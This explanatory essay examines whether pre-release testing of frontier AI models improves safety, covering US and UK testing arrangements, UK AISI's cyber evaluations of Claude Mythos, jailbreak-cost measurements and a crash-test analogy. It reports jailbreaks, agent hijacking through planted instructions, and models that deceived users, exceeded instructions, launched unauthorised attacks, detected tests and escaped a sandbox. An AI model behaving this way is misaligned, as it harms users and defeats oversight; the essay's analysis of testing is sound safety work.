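# Can testing frontier AI models before release make them safe?

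## What vetting is and why its value is disputed

In AI policy, vetting means testing and reviewing a model before release to decide whether to release it and on what terms. The developer or a government may make that decision, and either may call in an outside evaluator. Vetting mostly concerns frontier models, which are general-purpose models among the most capable of their time. Developers now vet these models routinely, but models that pass still go wrong after release. Users trick them into giving help they should refuse, criminals use them to break into computers, and the models occasionally do things nobody asked for. These failures raise the question of how much safety vetting can provide.

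Officials had doubts about this before 2026. In December 2024 Elizabeth Kelly, who then ran the US government's AI testing institute, told a Reuters conference that a model's safeguards could be easy to get around. She said it was hard to recommend best practices "when we don't actually know which ones work and which ones don't", as Insurance Journal reported in *AI Safety Is Hard to Steer With Science in Flux* (2024).

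By the spring of 2026, the question of whether testing could make models safe had become much more important, mainly because of hacking. According to a commentary on Mondaq, a legal analysis site, US policy changed because of models that could find and exploit serious software flaws at scale and on their own. Its examples are OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber and Anthropic's Claude Mythos, which Anthropic had held back from general release after its own tests. The Trump administration, which had revoked its predecessor's AI order on its first day in office, began drafting its own testing scheme.

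### Models, systems and three kinds of test

A model is the trained network. People use a system, which is the model plus its filters, tools, permissions, monitoring and the human procedures around it. Many of the filters are classifiers, separate models that screen inputs or outputs and block those they classify as dangerous.

The distinction matters because the same model can be used in very different systems. A flawed model in a chat window can only write text, but the same model can delete a database if it has permission to read files and run commands inside a company's network. Testing the model alone cannot show how much damage the flaw will do, because that depends on what the operator has connected the model to.

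Testers ask three different questions about a model, and each has its own kind of test.

- **Capability tests** measure what a model can do. A tester might hand it the source code of a web browser and see whether it finds an unknown flaw and writes a working attack.
- **Safeguard tests** measure how hard it is to make a protected model give help it is meant to refuse. Specialists might spend a week trying to get instructions for a nerve agent out of a chatbot.
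- **Behaviour tests** look for what a model tends to do unprompted. A tester might set a programming task that has no honest solution and check whether the model admits failure or fakes a result.

An input that defeats the safeguards is a jailbreak, and a universal jailbreak works across a whole class of requests.

A model's result on one kind of test is a poor guide to its results on the others. A model with alarming hacking skills may have strong safeguards, and a weak model may lie constantly. The tests also require different versions of the model. To learn the most a model can do, testers want its safeguards off, because refusals would hide its abilities. Their result then describes what someone could do with the model after bypassing every safeguard. Measuring how hard the safeguards are to bypass requires a separate test.

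### Who does the testing

Developers do most of the vetting. They have the model for longest and can watch it during training. They usually publish some of their results at release in a document called a system card. The usual argument for having outsiders vet the model as well is that developers want to sell it.

Two government bodies do much of this testing: the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which is part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), and the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI). Among private evaluators, METR is best known for measuring how long and complicated a task an AI agent can finish on its own, and Apollo Research for testing whether models deceive the people they work for.

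All of these outsiders depend on somebody giving them access, and that decision can change quickly. In September 2026 the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give UK AISI new models before release. It first wanted to make sure that American systems were secure, according to *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026), a Reuters story in Deccan Chronicle. The administration dropped the request within about three weeks, according to *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026), a Straits Times report citing the Telegraph. The quality of British testing does not seem to have figured in either decision.

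### The American arrangement

In early May 2026, the New York Times reported that the White House was considering an executive order on testing new models. Axios, in *Trump administration considering safety review for new AI models*, added that officials were discussing a plan for the Pentagon to lead safety testing of models that federal, state and local governments use. Axios described a split between economic and technology advisers, who worried about slowing releases, and national security officials, who worried about a major cyberattack using AI. Some of the ideas resembled parts of the order that Trump had revoked, which required developers to send the government the results of their own safety tests.

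On May 5 CAISI announced testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. It already had agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic from August 2024, which it had renegotiated to fit the new administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI*. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* reports more than 40 completed evaluations, some of them on unreleased models. Developers often give CAISI versions with reduced or removed safeguards, so much of this work is capability testing in the sense above. NIST gave "voluntary product improvements" as one aim of the agreements and listed no power to stop a release.

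President Trump signed the executive order on June 2, giving the government up to 30 days with a model. An earlier draft, which the White House abandoned in May, would have allowed up to 90 days, and some in the industry had wanted 14, according to the lobbying firm BGR in *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026).

Under section 3 of the order, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, a group of agencies had 60 days to build two things. One was a classified process for measuring the "advanced cyber capabilities" of AI models. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) uses it to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". The other was a voluntary framework with three parts:

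1. Developers can ask the government whether a model under development is covered.
2. They can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they release it to "other trusted partners".
3. They can work with the government to choose those partners, who get the model early so that they can strengthen the defences of critical infrastructure.

The period in the second part ends when the model is released to trusted partners, though press accounts often shorten this to "30 days before release". The public may get the model later still. The order provides for testing a model's capability in only one field, hacking, and not for testing its safeguards or behaviour. It sets out no consequences if a model does badly, and one clause rules out reading the section as authority for compulsory licensing. Officials might do more with a model once they have it, but the order does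 not require them to.

In *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), the Federation of American Scientists objected that the NSA director both sets the threshold and judges which models cross it, with no qualified outsider in a position to catch a mistake. It proposed bringing in federally funded research centres as independent assessors, since they already hold security clearances and take no money from the developers. Cleared agencies would keep the final decision.

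A White House official confirmed that the agencies finished the framework by their deadline at the start of August. Stanciuc (2026), in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers*, described the tests as voluntary assessments of a model's offensive abilities. The White House did not publish the text. It briefed selected companies at staff level and planned to give details only to those taking part, according to Axios in *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps*.

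Protect Democracy, a nonprofit that favours rigorous testing but objects to the secrecy, requested the framework's text under the Freedom of Information Act and sued on September 1. The first release ran to 132 pages. The AI critic Gary Marcus wrote in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (2026) that nearly everything of interest was blacked out. On October 30 the government refused to release the rest. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) summarises the index that came with the refusal, which lists 30 records totalling 60 pages. One is a seven-page document called "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models", dated July 31. Another 28 are messages telling AI companies which trusted partners the government had cleared for early access. The earliest message is dated June 25, so officials were already clearing partners about five weeks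 before the date on the framework document.

That refusal is the latest known position. The Information reported it in early November in *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*, and noted that the two sides had reached an agreement in September after the suit. Bot Mutiny found no court ruling on the government's reasons, which include a risk of "grave damage to national security".

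There are decent reasons to keep some of this secret, since a developer can train a model to pass a test it has seen, and a detailed hacking benchmark would be useful to hackers. But the government could publish which kinds of tests it runs and what it does with a bad result without revealing any test questions. Currently, nobody outside the process can tell whether vetting has made any model safer.

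Outsiders also cannot tell how voluntary the arrangement is. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) calls it a "de facto" licensing system. *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen, 2026), written for Protect Democracy, says the executive branch is now choosing which companies can release their products. Neither description matches the wording of the order, but both are easier to believe after the government forced Anthropic to withdraw its Fable 5 model in June.

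### Two views of what vetting is worth

Supporters of vetting argue that even if tests miss some weaknesses, others are obvious to a competent outsider. They think it is much better to find these before release, when the developer can still retrain the model, add a filter or restrict access, and no user has come to harm. A company that expects government specialists to attack its safeguards also has a reason to strengthen them beforehand and to pay for people who know how. On this view, the main fault of the American scheme is that it is too weak. Olaizola Rosenblat (2026), in *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, judged that the June order provides the basic structure for a workable regime but fails to make it mandatory.

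Sceptics argue that testing can cover only a sample of the situations a model may face in use. Tests last a few weeks, while people can phrase requests in endless ways, connect the model to tools its testers never saw, and keep attacking it for years. A model that behaves well on the inputs its testers tried may also fail on slightly different or hostile ones. More testing covers more situations but never all of them, so it cannot make an unreliable model reliable. The sceptics conclude that engineers should treat the model as a component that will sometimes fail, and use permissions, monitoring and human checks to limit the damage. This approach, called defence in depth, relies on several layers of protection so that the failure of one does not by itself cause harm.

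Ahmed Hamza, a computer scientist at the University of Colorado Boulder, thinks it may be extremely difficult, "if not impossible", to guarantee that a model is safe against malicious users. He made the argument in a May 2026 article for The Conversation, which Westword republished as *White House Wants to Vet Powerful AI Models for Risks*. He says protections added from outside do not hold, citing researchers who showed in 2025 that any filter imposed on an existing model is unreliable. He concludes that good judgment has to be part of the model itself. But he says software engineers do not know how to build reliable protections into a model either, and some models can fake good behaviour.

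If both halves are right, nobody can guarantee that a model is safe, and an official would be wrong to present a passed test as proof of safety. The protections can still be useful. A filter that stops nineteen attacks in twenty is unreliable, but most attackers will fail to get past it on a given try. In one of Hamza's own examples, a group that Anthropic suspected of working for the Chinese government used Claude to attack roughly 30 targets and got into a few. The model's safeguards had failed, but Anthropic disrupted the campaign and limited the damage by banning accounts, warning the victims and working with the authorities.

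The two views are compatible. A developer can test a model thoroughly, fix any problems found, and give the model only the permissions its job requires. The views conflict only when someone treats vetting as a guarantee and relaxes the other protections because the model passed.

**Meaningful safety**, a measurable fall in expected harm, is therefore a more useful standard for judging vetting than certainty. Expected harm is the total you get by multiplying the probability of each way a model could do damage by the size of that damage, and adding up the results. Vetting delivers meaningful safety if that total is lower than it would have been without vetting.

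Testing can reduce the expected harm from AI models, but wider use of the models that pass can cancel the reduction, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose one model in five has a serious flaw, and releasing a flawed model does 100 units of harm. Expected harm is then 20 units per model. If tests catch half of the flawed models and the developers repair them, one released model in ten is still flawed, and expected harm falls to 10. Now suppose that customers give a model far wider access to their systems because it has passed, so that a flaw does 200 units of harm. Expected harm returns to 20, even though the tests still catch half of the flawed models.

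## What tests before release can catch

Each of the three kinds of test has led a developer to change its plans for a model. How much a test catches depends heavily on how the testers run it. UK AISI's evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced on April 7, 2026, is a good example to follow because the institute published the test conditions along with the results.

### A vetting round, step by step

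Testers start with a harm that somebody could do with the model and turn it into a task whose outcome they can observe. For one test, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) started with an attacker who is already inside a company's network and wants control of all of it. AISI already had capture-the-flag challenges, in which a model must break into a target and retrieve a hidden piece of text, but these test one skill at a time, and a real attack chains dozens of steps across many machines. AISI therefore built a simulated corporate network called The Last Ones, which takes 32 steps to take over. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* estimates that a person would need about 20 hours to complete them.

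The developer then supplies a version of the model. Testers need to know which one, because a checkpoint (a copy saved at one point in training) can perform quite differently from a copy saved a few weeks later. They also need a version that suits what they are testing. When UK AISI attacked OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse in 2025, the resources OpenAI supplied included "helpful-only" models, which lack some of the usual guardrails, and unreleased prototypes of the safeguards, according to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025).

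Testers may get anything from an ordinary account to a view of the developer's internal tools. In the biological work, OpenAI let UK AISI read its internal policy on misuse and the written reasoning of the models that monitor conversations. It also switched off some protections so that the testers could attack the others separately, and stopped its enforcement system from banning their accounts. This extra access, which real attackers don't have, makes testing faster and exposes flaws that outsiders would struggle to find, so criminals would not necessarily have found the same flaws as the testers.

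The next step is elicitation, which means drawing out the most a model can do. UK AISI explicitly told Mythos to attack, gave it access to the network and ran ten attempts at The Last Ones. Each attempt could use up to 100 million tokens, the word fragments a model reads and writes. Mythos was still getting further with more tokens when it reached that limit, and the institute expected it to do better with a higher limit.

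Testers can learn more by counting the steps a model completes than by scoring it pass or fail. Mythos completed the whole attack in three of its ten attempts, and no earlier model had completed it even once, so a pass-or-fail score would have put every earlier model at zero. UK AISI also counted the steps. Mythos averaged 22 of the 32, and the next best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. This result was a useful warning that an older model could get halfway through a network takeover.

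The testers report to the developer and sometimes to the public. Developers want some say over when findings are published. In September 2026 OpenAI published seven principles for outside assessors, which include giving the developer time to fix findings before publication (Constantin 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*). A delay makes sense for a flaw that attackers could exploit, but less sense for a finding that a model deceives its users, because customers could protect themselves as soon as they knew.

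Finally, the developer usually decides what to do with the results. UK AISI's evaluation of Mythos has no pass mark and includes no recommendation about release. Some developers set thresholds beforehand that trigger specific precautions. In August 2026 OpenAI ran internal tests on its unreleased model Astra and announced that it could not rule out "critical" hacking abilities. Without waiting for proof that Astra had these abilities, it expanded its safety testing and paused internal activities that did not meet stricter security requirements, as reported in Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). By late September OpenAI had released the model as GPT-6 Astra.

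### Why a capability test sets a lower bound

A model that takes over a test network has shown that it can, but a model that fails may still have the ability. The testers may have worded the instructions badly, left out a useful tool or stopped too early.

A little notation makes the asymmetry precise. Call a way of using the model a method, *m*. It covers the instructions, the tools, the number of attempts and the computing budget. Let *s(m)* be the score that the model gets with that method. The model's capability *C* is the highest score that any method would produce:

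*C* = max *s(m)*, over all possible methods *m*

Testers try a handful of methods and report the best score, so a capability test sets a lower bound on what a model can do. The model might score far higher with a method they didn't try. Trying more methods can raise the reported score but never lower it.

A failed test can provide little evidence about the ability it was meant to measure, as happened with UK AISI's second simulation, Cooling Tower. It represents an attack on operational technology, the computers that run industrial equipment. Mythos got stuck in the ordinary office-computing part of the network and did not complete the simulation, so, as the institute pointed out, the result gave almost no evidence about its skill with industrial systems. The Decoder reported that a later checkpoint of Mythos completed both simulations, finishing The Last Ones in six of ten attempts instead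 of three. The improvement may have come from further training, so it does not prove that the earlier checkpoint had hidden abilities. But Anthropic gave its partners the later checkpoint, so any partner who treated the first result as the limit of Mythos's abilities would have underestimated the model they were using.

A model's success in a test also shows only that it can do the task in that test. UK AISI's test networks had no human defenders and lacked security tools that real companies often have. The test also did not penalize Mythos for actions that would have set off alarms. UK AISI concluded that Mythos could attack small, weakly defended networks once somebody had given it access, but could not say whether it would succeed against a well-defended one.

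A single working jailbreak proves that a safeguard can fail, but testers who find none in a week may just have needed more time.

A model's failure on a test is still useful evidence. A model that can't do beginner tasks, even with its safeguards off and a large budget, is very unlikely to be able to take over a corporate network. According to UK AISI, the best models could barely complete beginner-level hacking tasks two years before the Mythos test. Testers could therefore be fairly confident that those models weren't capable of much worse. It is harder to be confident about a model that gets through half or two thirds of an attack, because a better prompt or a bigger budget might let it finish.

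OpenAI's decision to act because it "cannot rule out" an ability is a sensible response to this problem. A developer that waits for proof of danger may get it when a criminal finds a better method than its testers did. Acting without proof does mean that some harmless models will reach users late.

### Cases where testing changed a decision

In April 2026 Anthropic gave Claude Mythos only to a limited group of partners who would use it for defence, under an initiative called Project Glasswing, according to the security company Airbus Protect (2026). The ability to find software flaws helps attackers, but it also helps companies repair flaws in their own products if they find them first. Early access is meant to let defenders make those repairs before attackers have a similar model.

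Anthropic based the decision on its own testing. UK AISI published its results after the announcement, so they support the decision but may not have influenced it. Besides the simulated attack, the institute tested Mythos on its expert-level capture-the-flag challenges, which no model could complete before April 2025, and Mythos solved 73% of them.

Quinn, in *Is Mythos as Dangerous as Anthropic Claims?*, was more sceptical, and stressed that UK AISI could not tell whether Mythos threatened well-defended systems. This is a fair objection to the most dramatic descriptions of the model, but a weaker one to withholding the model, because many organisations have poor defences and attackers can choose to target them.

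The restriction gave defenders time to make repairs, but it did not reduce what Mythos could do. Its benefit depended on the repairs they made in that time. Other developers were also catching up. In its report on the later Mythos checkpoint, The Decoder already grouped OpenAI's GPT-5.5 with it as a model whose capabilities exceeded what UK AISI's tests could measure.

OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026 in ChatGPT and in Codex, its coding tool. On September 28 the Wall Street Journal reported that the company had dropped the release over concerns researchers raised during internal testing (CNA, 2026, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests*). OpenAI confirmed it the same day. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said the model showed high levels of deception. It would also go beyond what a user had asked for without checking back (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI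 Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*).

These results come from behaviour tests, and the two behaviours are worse together than either is alone. If a model exceeds its instructions and admits it, the user has a chance to undo the damage, but if the model conceals what it did, the user may not find out until much later.

Press accounts disagree about whether OpenAI cancelled the model or postponed it. The Associated Press's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (2026) called it a delay, while Ray reported that OpenAI would not release it. Both are partly right, because according to Jackson's *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* (2026), OpenAI dropped GPT-6.1 Astra but said it would keep using the same base model for later versions of GPT-6 while it worked on the failings. A successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out in November.

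It looks like a company really did give up revenue because of a test result. The announcement came a day before OpenAI's developer conference, and some users were promising to switch to Anthropic. Some people will still suspect a publicity stunt, as Jackson expected.

Also on September 28, UK AISI published a report on GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI had already released. In simulations, the model carried out attacks that nobody had authorised, and at a higher rate than earlier OpenAI models. It invented identities to deceive software developers, delivered malicious code to open-source projects, and used fake accounts to argue against accurate security reviews. The model often seemed to know that it was in a simulation, which makes the finding harder to interpret, but it also attacked targets that it had described as real. So OpenAI stopped one model for bad behaviour while continuing to sell its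 predecessor, which also had serious behavioural problems.

Jackson thought that OpenAI had made the right decision and that no private company should be the one making it.

In July 2025 OpenAI released ChatGPT Agent, which could browse the web and operate a computer on a user's behalf. CAISI found two security flaws in it. Under certain conditions, an attacker could have taken remote control of the computer systems the agent could reach in that session and impersonated the user on other websites where the user had logged in.

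The CAISI team at first thought the flaws were useless to attackers, because the product's other security measures blocked them. It then combined them with agent hijacking, in which an attacker plants instructions in material that the agent reads. The combined attack worked about half the time. The team had used ChatGPT Agent itself to help look for the flaws. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day of hearing about them.

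CAISI's work on ChatGPT Agent was a success for government testing, but only partly for testing before release. CAISI used its early access to learn how the system worked, but the attacks that revealed the flaws came after release, so the public was exposed to those flaws for a time.

UK AISI began working on OpenAI's biological safeguards in May 2025, before the launches of ChatGPT Agent in July and GPT-5 in August, and continued through both, with meetings about once a week. The testers attacked a prototype, OpenAI strengthened it, and the testers attacked again. The testers submitted more than a dozen detailed reports. One set of flaws let harmful material into or out of the product without triggering moderation, and OpenAI fixed them by changing the product's configuration. It dealt with other findings by retraining classifiers or changing how it enforced its policies.

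By the end of testing, UK AISI judged the safeguards substantially stronger. Its testers could still find universal jailbreaks, but only with sophisticated techniques, and developing one triggered many warnings. An ordinary attacker would probably have lost their account before succeeding. The testing had made attacks harder but not impossible, which is about the most a round of safeguard testing can achieve.

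Nearly all of these details come from OpenAI, which had good reason to present the collaboration as a success. NIST's *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation* (2025) confirms that CAISI and UK AISI worked on the companies' systems, but it does not describe the flaws and refers readers to the companies' own posts for details of the improvements.

### Limits that money and law could remove

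Testers often have too little time. Some now get days with a model where they used to get weeks, according to Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*. Having less time can easily change the result. If Mythos had a 30% chance of completing The Last Ones on each attempt, a team with time for only three attempts would have about a one in three chance of never seeing it succeed.

Many outside testers also have to share a single connection to the model, which accepts a limited number of requests. They reach the limit quickly and cannot run large evaluations before the release date. Mythos kept improving up to 100 million tokens per attempt, so testers limited to fewer tokens may never see what a model can do. Developers could solve this by reserving more computing capacity for testers, though they would have less to sell.

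Good tests are also expensive to build. EquiStamp, an evaluation company, was asked for a harder version of a popular hacking benchmark that would use serious unpublished software flaws. Chris Canal, who runs the company, told Axios that he would have to buy information about such flaws on the market, where one can cost $50,000 to $100,000 and the Russian and North Korean governments bid up the price. At those prices, a benchmark with only 20 flaws would cost $1 million to $2 million. It would also lose much of its value once the software makers repaired the flaws or the answers appeared in a model's training data.

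One frontier developer told Canal not to worry, because its model could find new flaws on the open internet. That would save money, but the developer would be looking for test material in software that other people depend on.

Many models now score so high on cheaper, routine hacking tests that the tests can no longer separate them. Amin Karbasi, chief AI scientist at Cisco, said that if everyone scores 95%, companies may be training on the benchmark. Whether or not they are, a near-perfect score doesn't show how much harder a task the model could manage. UK AISI plans to add active monitoring and real-time incident response to its simulated networks, which should make them harder and more realistic. Public budgets fund work like this at CAISI and UK AISI, so governments that want better tests can pay for them.

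Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, thinks that short testing periods, restricted access and expensive benchmarks all result from companies letting outsiders test their private models voluntarily, which means "you have to stay on their good side". He is probably right about time and access, since testers who depend on a company's permission are poorly placed to demand more of either. But an undiscovered software flaw for use in a benchmark would cost just as much if the law guaranteed testers access.

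Governments can also obstruct testing before release. In September 2026, the US Office of the National Cyber Director asked Anthropic to keep Claude Opus 5.5 from UK AISI, and OpenAI to do the same with GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. The companies had launched all three models on September 22. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) reports that a US official called this the policy for every new frontier model. By this account, the companies were doing what the White House had asked, though some coverage presented the episode as a snub by the companies. The administration soon reversed course, but if British testers have to wait for American officials to finish, they may get a model only after the public does.

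A law could guarantee a minimum testing period and enough computing capacity for each tester, and an agreement between the two governments could set who tests when. Whether a law should also require developers to submit their models depends partly on how developers would respond.

### Limits that would remain

More time and money would let testers try more methods, but the sceptics' point about coverage would still hold. A well-funded team can find many of the obvious attacks and some of the clever ones, but it won't know how many it missed.

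Harder benchmarks would help only for a while. UK AISI built The Last Ones to measure abilities that its older tests could not, and the later Mythos checkpoint finished it in more than half of its attempts. Testers have to keep building new tests, and for the most capable models they may not know that a test is too easy until a model has passed it.

Simulations will also continue to differ from the real world. Testers can add defenders and alarms to a practice network, but they cannot test a model on a working hospital's network. Some models can detect when they are being tested, and more realistic simulations may reduce that problem without removing it.

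Some discoveries also depend on someone having the right idea, which can't be scheduled. CAISI found both flaws in ChatGPT Agent before it understood that they were dangerous. It needed people who knew about conventional hacking and AI agents to see how the flaws could be combined. If testing had ended a little earlier, CAISI might have recorded them as harmless.

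## How vetting changes what developers invest in

Expecting a test gives a developer a reason to strengthen its model beforehand, but how much it spends depends largely on how much a bad result would harm it.

### When a safeguard is worth buying

A developer that cares only about money will pay for a safeguard if it costs less than the losses it can be expected to prevent. Call the cost of the safeguard *c*, and call *L* the developer's loss if testers find something serious enough to block the release. The chance of such a finding is *p₀* without the safeguard and *p₁* with it. The developer buys the safeguard when

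(*p₀* − *p₁*) × *L* > *c*

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a $20 million safeguard cuts a model's chance of failing a pre-release test from 40% to 10%. If failing blocks the release and costs the developer $100 million in delayed sales, the safeguard saves an expected $30 million, and the developer buys it. If failing costs only $10 million, perhaps because the developer can release the model anyway and only gets some bad press, the safeguard saves an expected $3 million, and the developer doesn't buy it. The safeguard is worth its price only if failing costs more than about $67 million.

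Developers have other reasons to buy safeguards. If this one were also expected to save $15 million in lawsuits and lost customers, a blocked release would only have to cost the developer about $17 million to make the safeguard worth buying. A modest penalty can therefore change the decision when other pressures have almost justified the spending.

A large penalty can also fail to make developers invest in safeguards. If officials block models for political reasons, a safeguard barely changes the chance of a block, so the penalty gives the developer little reason to pay for one. The developer may also find a cheaper way to lower its chance of failing, such as training the model on the test questions or hiring a more lenient tester.

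Carpenter and Ezell (2024) explain in *An FDA for AI?* that a drug regulator usually demands more evidence than a company would want for itself, so the company runs more trials than it otherwise would. Drug companies also make more money from new products than from old ones, so even a profitable company wants to stay on good terms with the regulator that will review its next application. AI developers release new models every few months, so a regulator that could reject them would probably have similar influence over developers.

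### Evidence that tested safeguards improve

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) measures the strength of safeguards by how long its experts need to find a universal jailbreak. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) compares two leading systems released six months apart. An expert needed 10 minutes to find and apply an attack that was already public on the first system, but the second took more than seven hours and required a new attack. Xander Davies gave two more comparisons in *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about the same team's work.

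| What the testers compared | Easier to break | Harder to break |
|---|---|---|
| Two systems released six months apart, biological misuse | 10 minutes | Over 7 hours |
| One model, different kinds of harmful request | About 10 minutes (other categories) | About 5 hours (biological misuse) |
| Recent models from different companies | About 30 minutes | About 5 hours |

The first row is the institute's main evidence of progress, a roughly fortyfold increase in the effort needed to jailbreak a system. But it compares only two systems, which the institute does not name, so they may come from different companies. Davies himself called expert time a "pretty rough metric". The extra hours will stop many amateurs, but a patient expert can still get in. The institute has broken every system it has tested, and its jailbreaks extract information about as accurate as what an unprotected model of similar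 ability would give.

The institute attributes the strength of a model's safeguards mostly to the effort and money that companies put into building and testing them. Davies gave separate classifiers and extra training against attacks as examples of this investment. Smarter models do not seem to get stronger safeguards automatically. Using data from a public attack competition, the institute found that differences in general ability explained only about 10% of the variation in how well models resisted attack.

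FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) also found large differences between companies. The nonprofit research group built a toolkit that automatically combines known jailbreak techniques, and ran several hundred thousand prompts against four leading models. It then estimated what an attacker would have to spend to find a universal jailbreak, meaning one that worked on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a field. It estimated that $58 was enough for xAI's Grok 4.5 in every field tested, and less than $300 for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. The toolkit found no universal jailbreak for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 or OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and FAR.AI estimated that finding one this way would cost more than $14,000. Every weakness it found belonged to a known type of attack for which other developers already had a defence, so the weaker companies could have improved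 their protection by investing in existing methods.

These prices are for an attacker who relies on the toolkit, and skilled people do better. Penligent's *GPT-5.6 SOL Jailbreaks and Agentic Cyber Risk*, citing OpenAI's system card, reports that UK AISI found universal jailbreaks for hacking in every round of testing before GPT-5.6 came out, some within hours. OpenAI dealt with the specific attacks reported to it before release. This result is hard to compare with the seven hours in the earlier test, because that test concerned biology.

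### Other explanations for the improvement

In *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), OpenAI said that its stricter safety requirements were slowing its releases. This is evidence that the company gives up something for safety, as it did when it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra. But it does not show that vetting was the reason, because OpenAI came under several other pressures at about the same time.

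In August OpenAI paused its frontier training and moved resources to safety after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it (Heath, 2026, *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*). OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and other organisations. OpenAI also cited its test results on GPT-6.1 Astra's hacking abilities. TechSpot noted that the slowdown came just over a week after Senator Bernie Sanders threatened Senate action against companies that did not slow down. Within a few weeks, the company had a test result, a real accident and a political threat to respond to. In September it held back Astra the day before AI executives were due to meet President Trump, according to the Associated Press.

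Customers can push developers in the same direction. Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former policy chief, who now runs a nonprofit that promotes independent audits, told Fortune (2026) that large businesses may demand audits of the models they buy. But competition can weaken a developer's commitments, because a company that sets its own penalty for failing a test can also reduce it when it becomes expensive. In April 2025, OpenAI wrote that it might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards (Fortune, 2025).

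The FAR.AI results fit the idea that vetting helps. Anthropic and OpenAI, whose models held up, had agreed to US government testing almost two years before Google DeepMind and xAI did. However, the companies that agreed first may already have cared most about safeguards, and UK AISI had been working with most of the leading developers anyway.

The most informative comparison may be within a single model, where biological safeguards took hours to break and others took minutes. The company's reputation and customers were the same for both, so neither explains the gap by itself. Testers had paid special attention to biology, which could explain it. But developers also have their own reasons to worry about biological weapons, and UK AISI suggests that a category with few legitimate uses may be easier to block without annoying ordinary users. There is fairly good evidence that spending money on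 safeguards improves them, but much less evidence about how much of that spending resulted from vetting.

### What happened when car crash tests changed

Car safety has much better data on how manufacturers respond to a new test. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American organisation funded by car insurers, crash-tests new cars and publishes ratings. It cannot stop a manufacturer from selling a car.

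In 2012 IIHS introduced the small overlap test, in which a car travelling at 40 mph hits a rigid barrier with a quarter of its width, on the driver's side. Nearly all cars already did well in an older test that used 40% of the width, but their drivers were still dying in crashes where a front corner hit a tree, a pole or another car, because such crashes bypass much of the structure that normally absorbs the impact.

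When the test began, only about 10% of cars earned a good rating and 40% were rated poor. Manufacturers responded quickly. By 2016, 13 of them had made structural changes to 97 vehicles, and nearly three quarters of those vehicles then earned a good rating, according to IIHS's *Small overlap gap* (2016). By 2023, virtually every car that IIHS tested was rated good.

The redesigned cars also seem to have protected people on real roads. IIHS's *Small overlap front crash rating program delivers real-world benefits* (2023) compared driver deaths in frontal crashes from 2012 to 2020. After adjusting for vehicle type, vehicle weight and driver characteristics, it found that drivers of cars rated good were 12% less likely to die than drivers of cars rated poor. Federal records do not identify small overlap crashes, so the study had to include all frontal crashes, and the effect in the crashes the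 test imitates is probably larger. Some of the difference could also come from other improvements in the better-rated cars. For AI safeguards, the measurements above show only that some became harder to break, not how much harm this prevented.

The same crash test also shows how manufacturers design cars for the test they are rated on. IIHS crashed seven small SUVs with good driver's-side ratings on the passenger's side, which it had not been rating. Only the Hyundai Tucson did well enough for a good rating. Three were acceptable, two were marginal and the Toyota RAV4 was poor. The barrier pushed 13 inches farther into the RAV4's passenger compartment than it had on the driver's side, and a door came open.

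Looking at the cars would have revealed only some of these differences. The RAV4 and the Nissan Rogue had different structures on the two sides, but the Subaru Forester and the Mazda CX-5 looked symmetrical and still protected passengers less than drivers. IIHS thought their makers had probably used stronger or slightly thicker material on one side.

Building for the driver first was reasonable, and IIHS had encouraged it. The passenger seat is often empty, and strengthening only one side let manufacturers improve more models sooner. But a buyer could easily have taken a good rating to cover the whole front of the car.

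IIHS also repeated the older 40% test on the passenger's side of two of the SUVs, including the RAV4, and both did well. IIHS explained that many cars are sold worldwide, and countries where people drive on the left run the test on that side. The RAV4's weakness on one side therefore appeared only in the crash that nobody but IIHS tested.

Once IIHS began rating the passenger's side in 2017, that side improved too. Cars.com's *10 Cars Pass IIHS' New Passenger-Side Crash Test* reported that 10 of the first 13 midsize cars earned good ratings. Safe Home Alabama's *Good Ratings for Five Small SUVs in Passenger-Side Small Overlap Crash Test* reported that 5 of 7 small SUVs did so in a later round. IIHS has since added a test for neck injuries, and in January 2026 it announced that only 4 of the first 18 small SUVs had earned a good rating, according to its *News releases*.

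### Building to the test in AI

The model whose safeguards took five hours to break on biology and ten minutes on other subjects is much like a car with one strong side. A developer with a limited budget is right to prioritise preventing help with biological weapons over preventing most other misuse. But a customer who reads that a model has strong safeguards may not realise how few subjects they protect well. The American order of June 2026 provides for testing only hacking ability, so if it changes what developers spend, the money will probably go mostly to safeguards against hacking.

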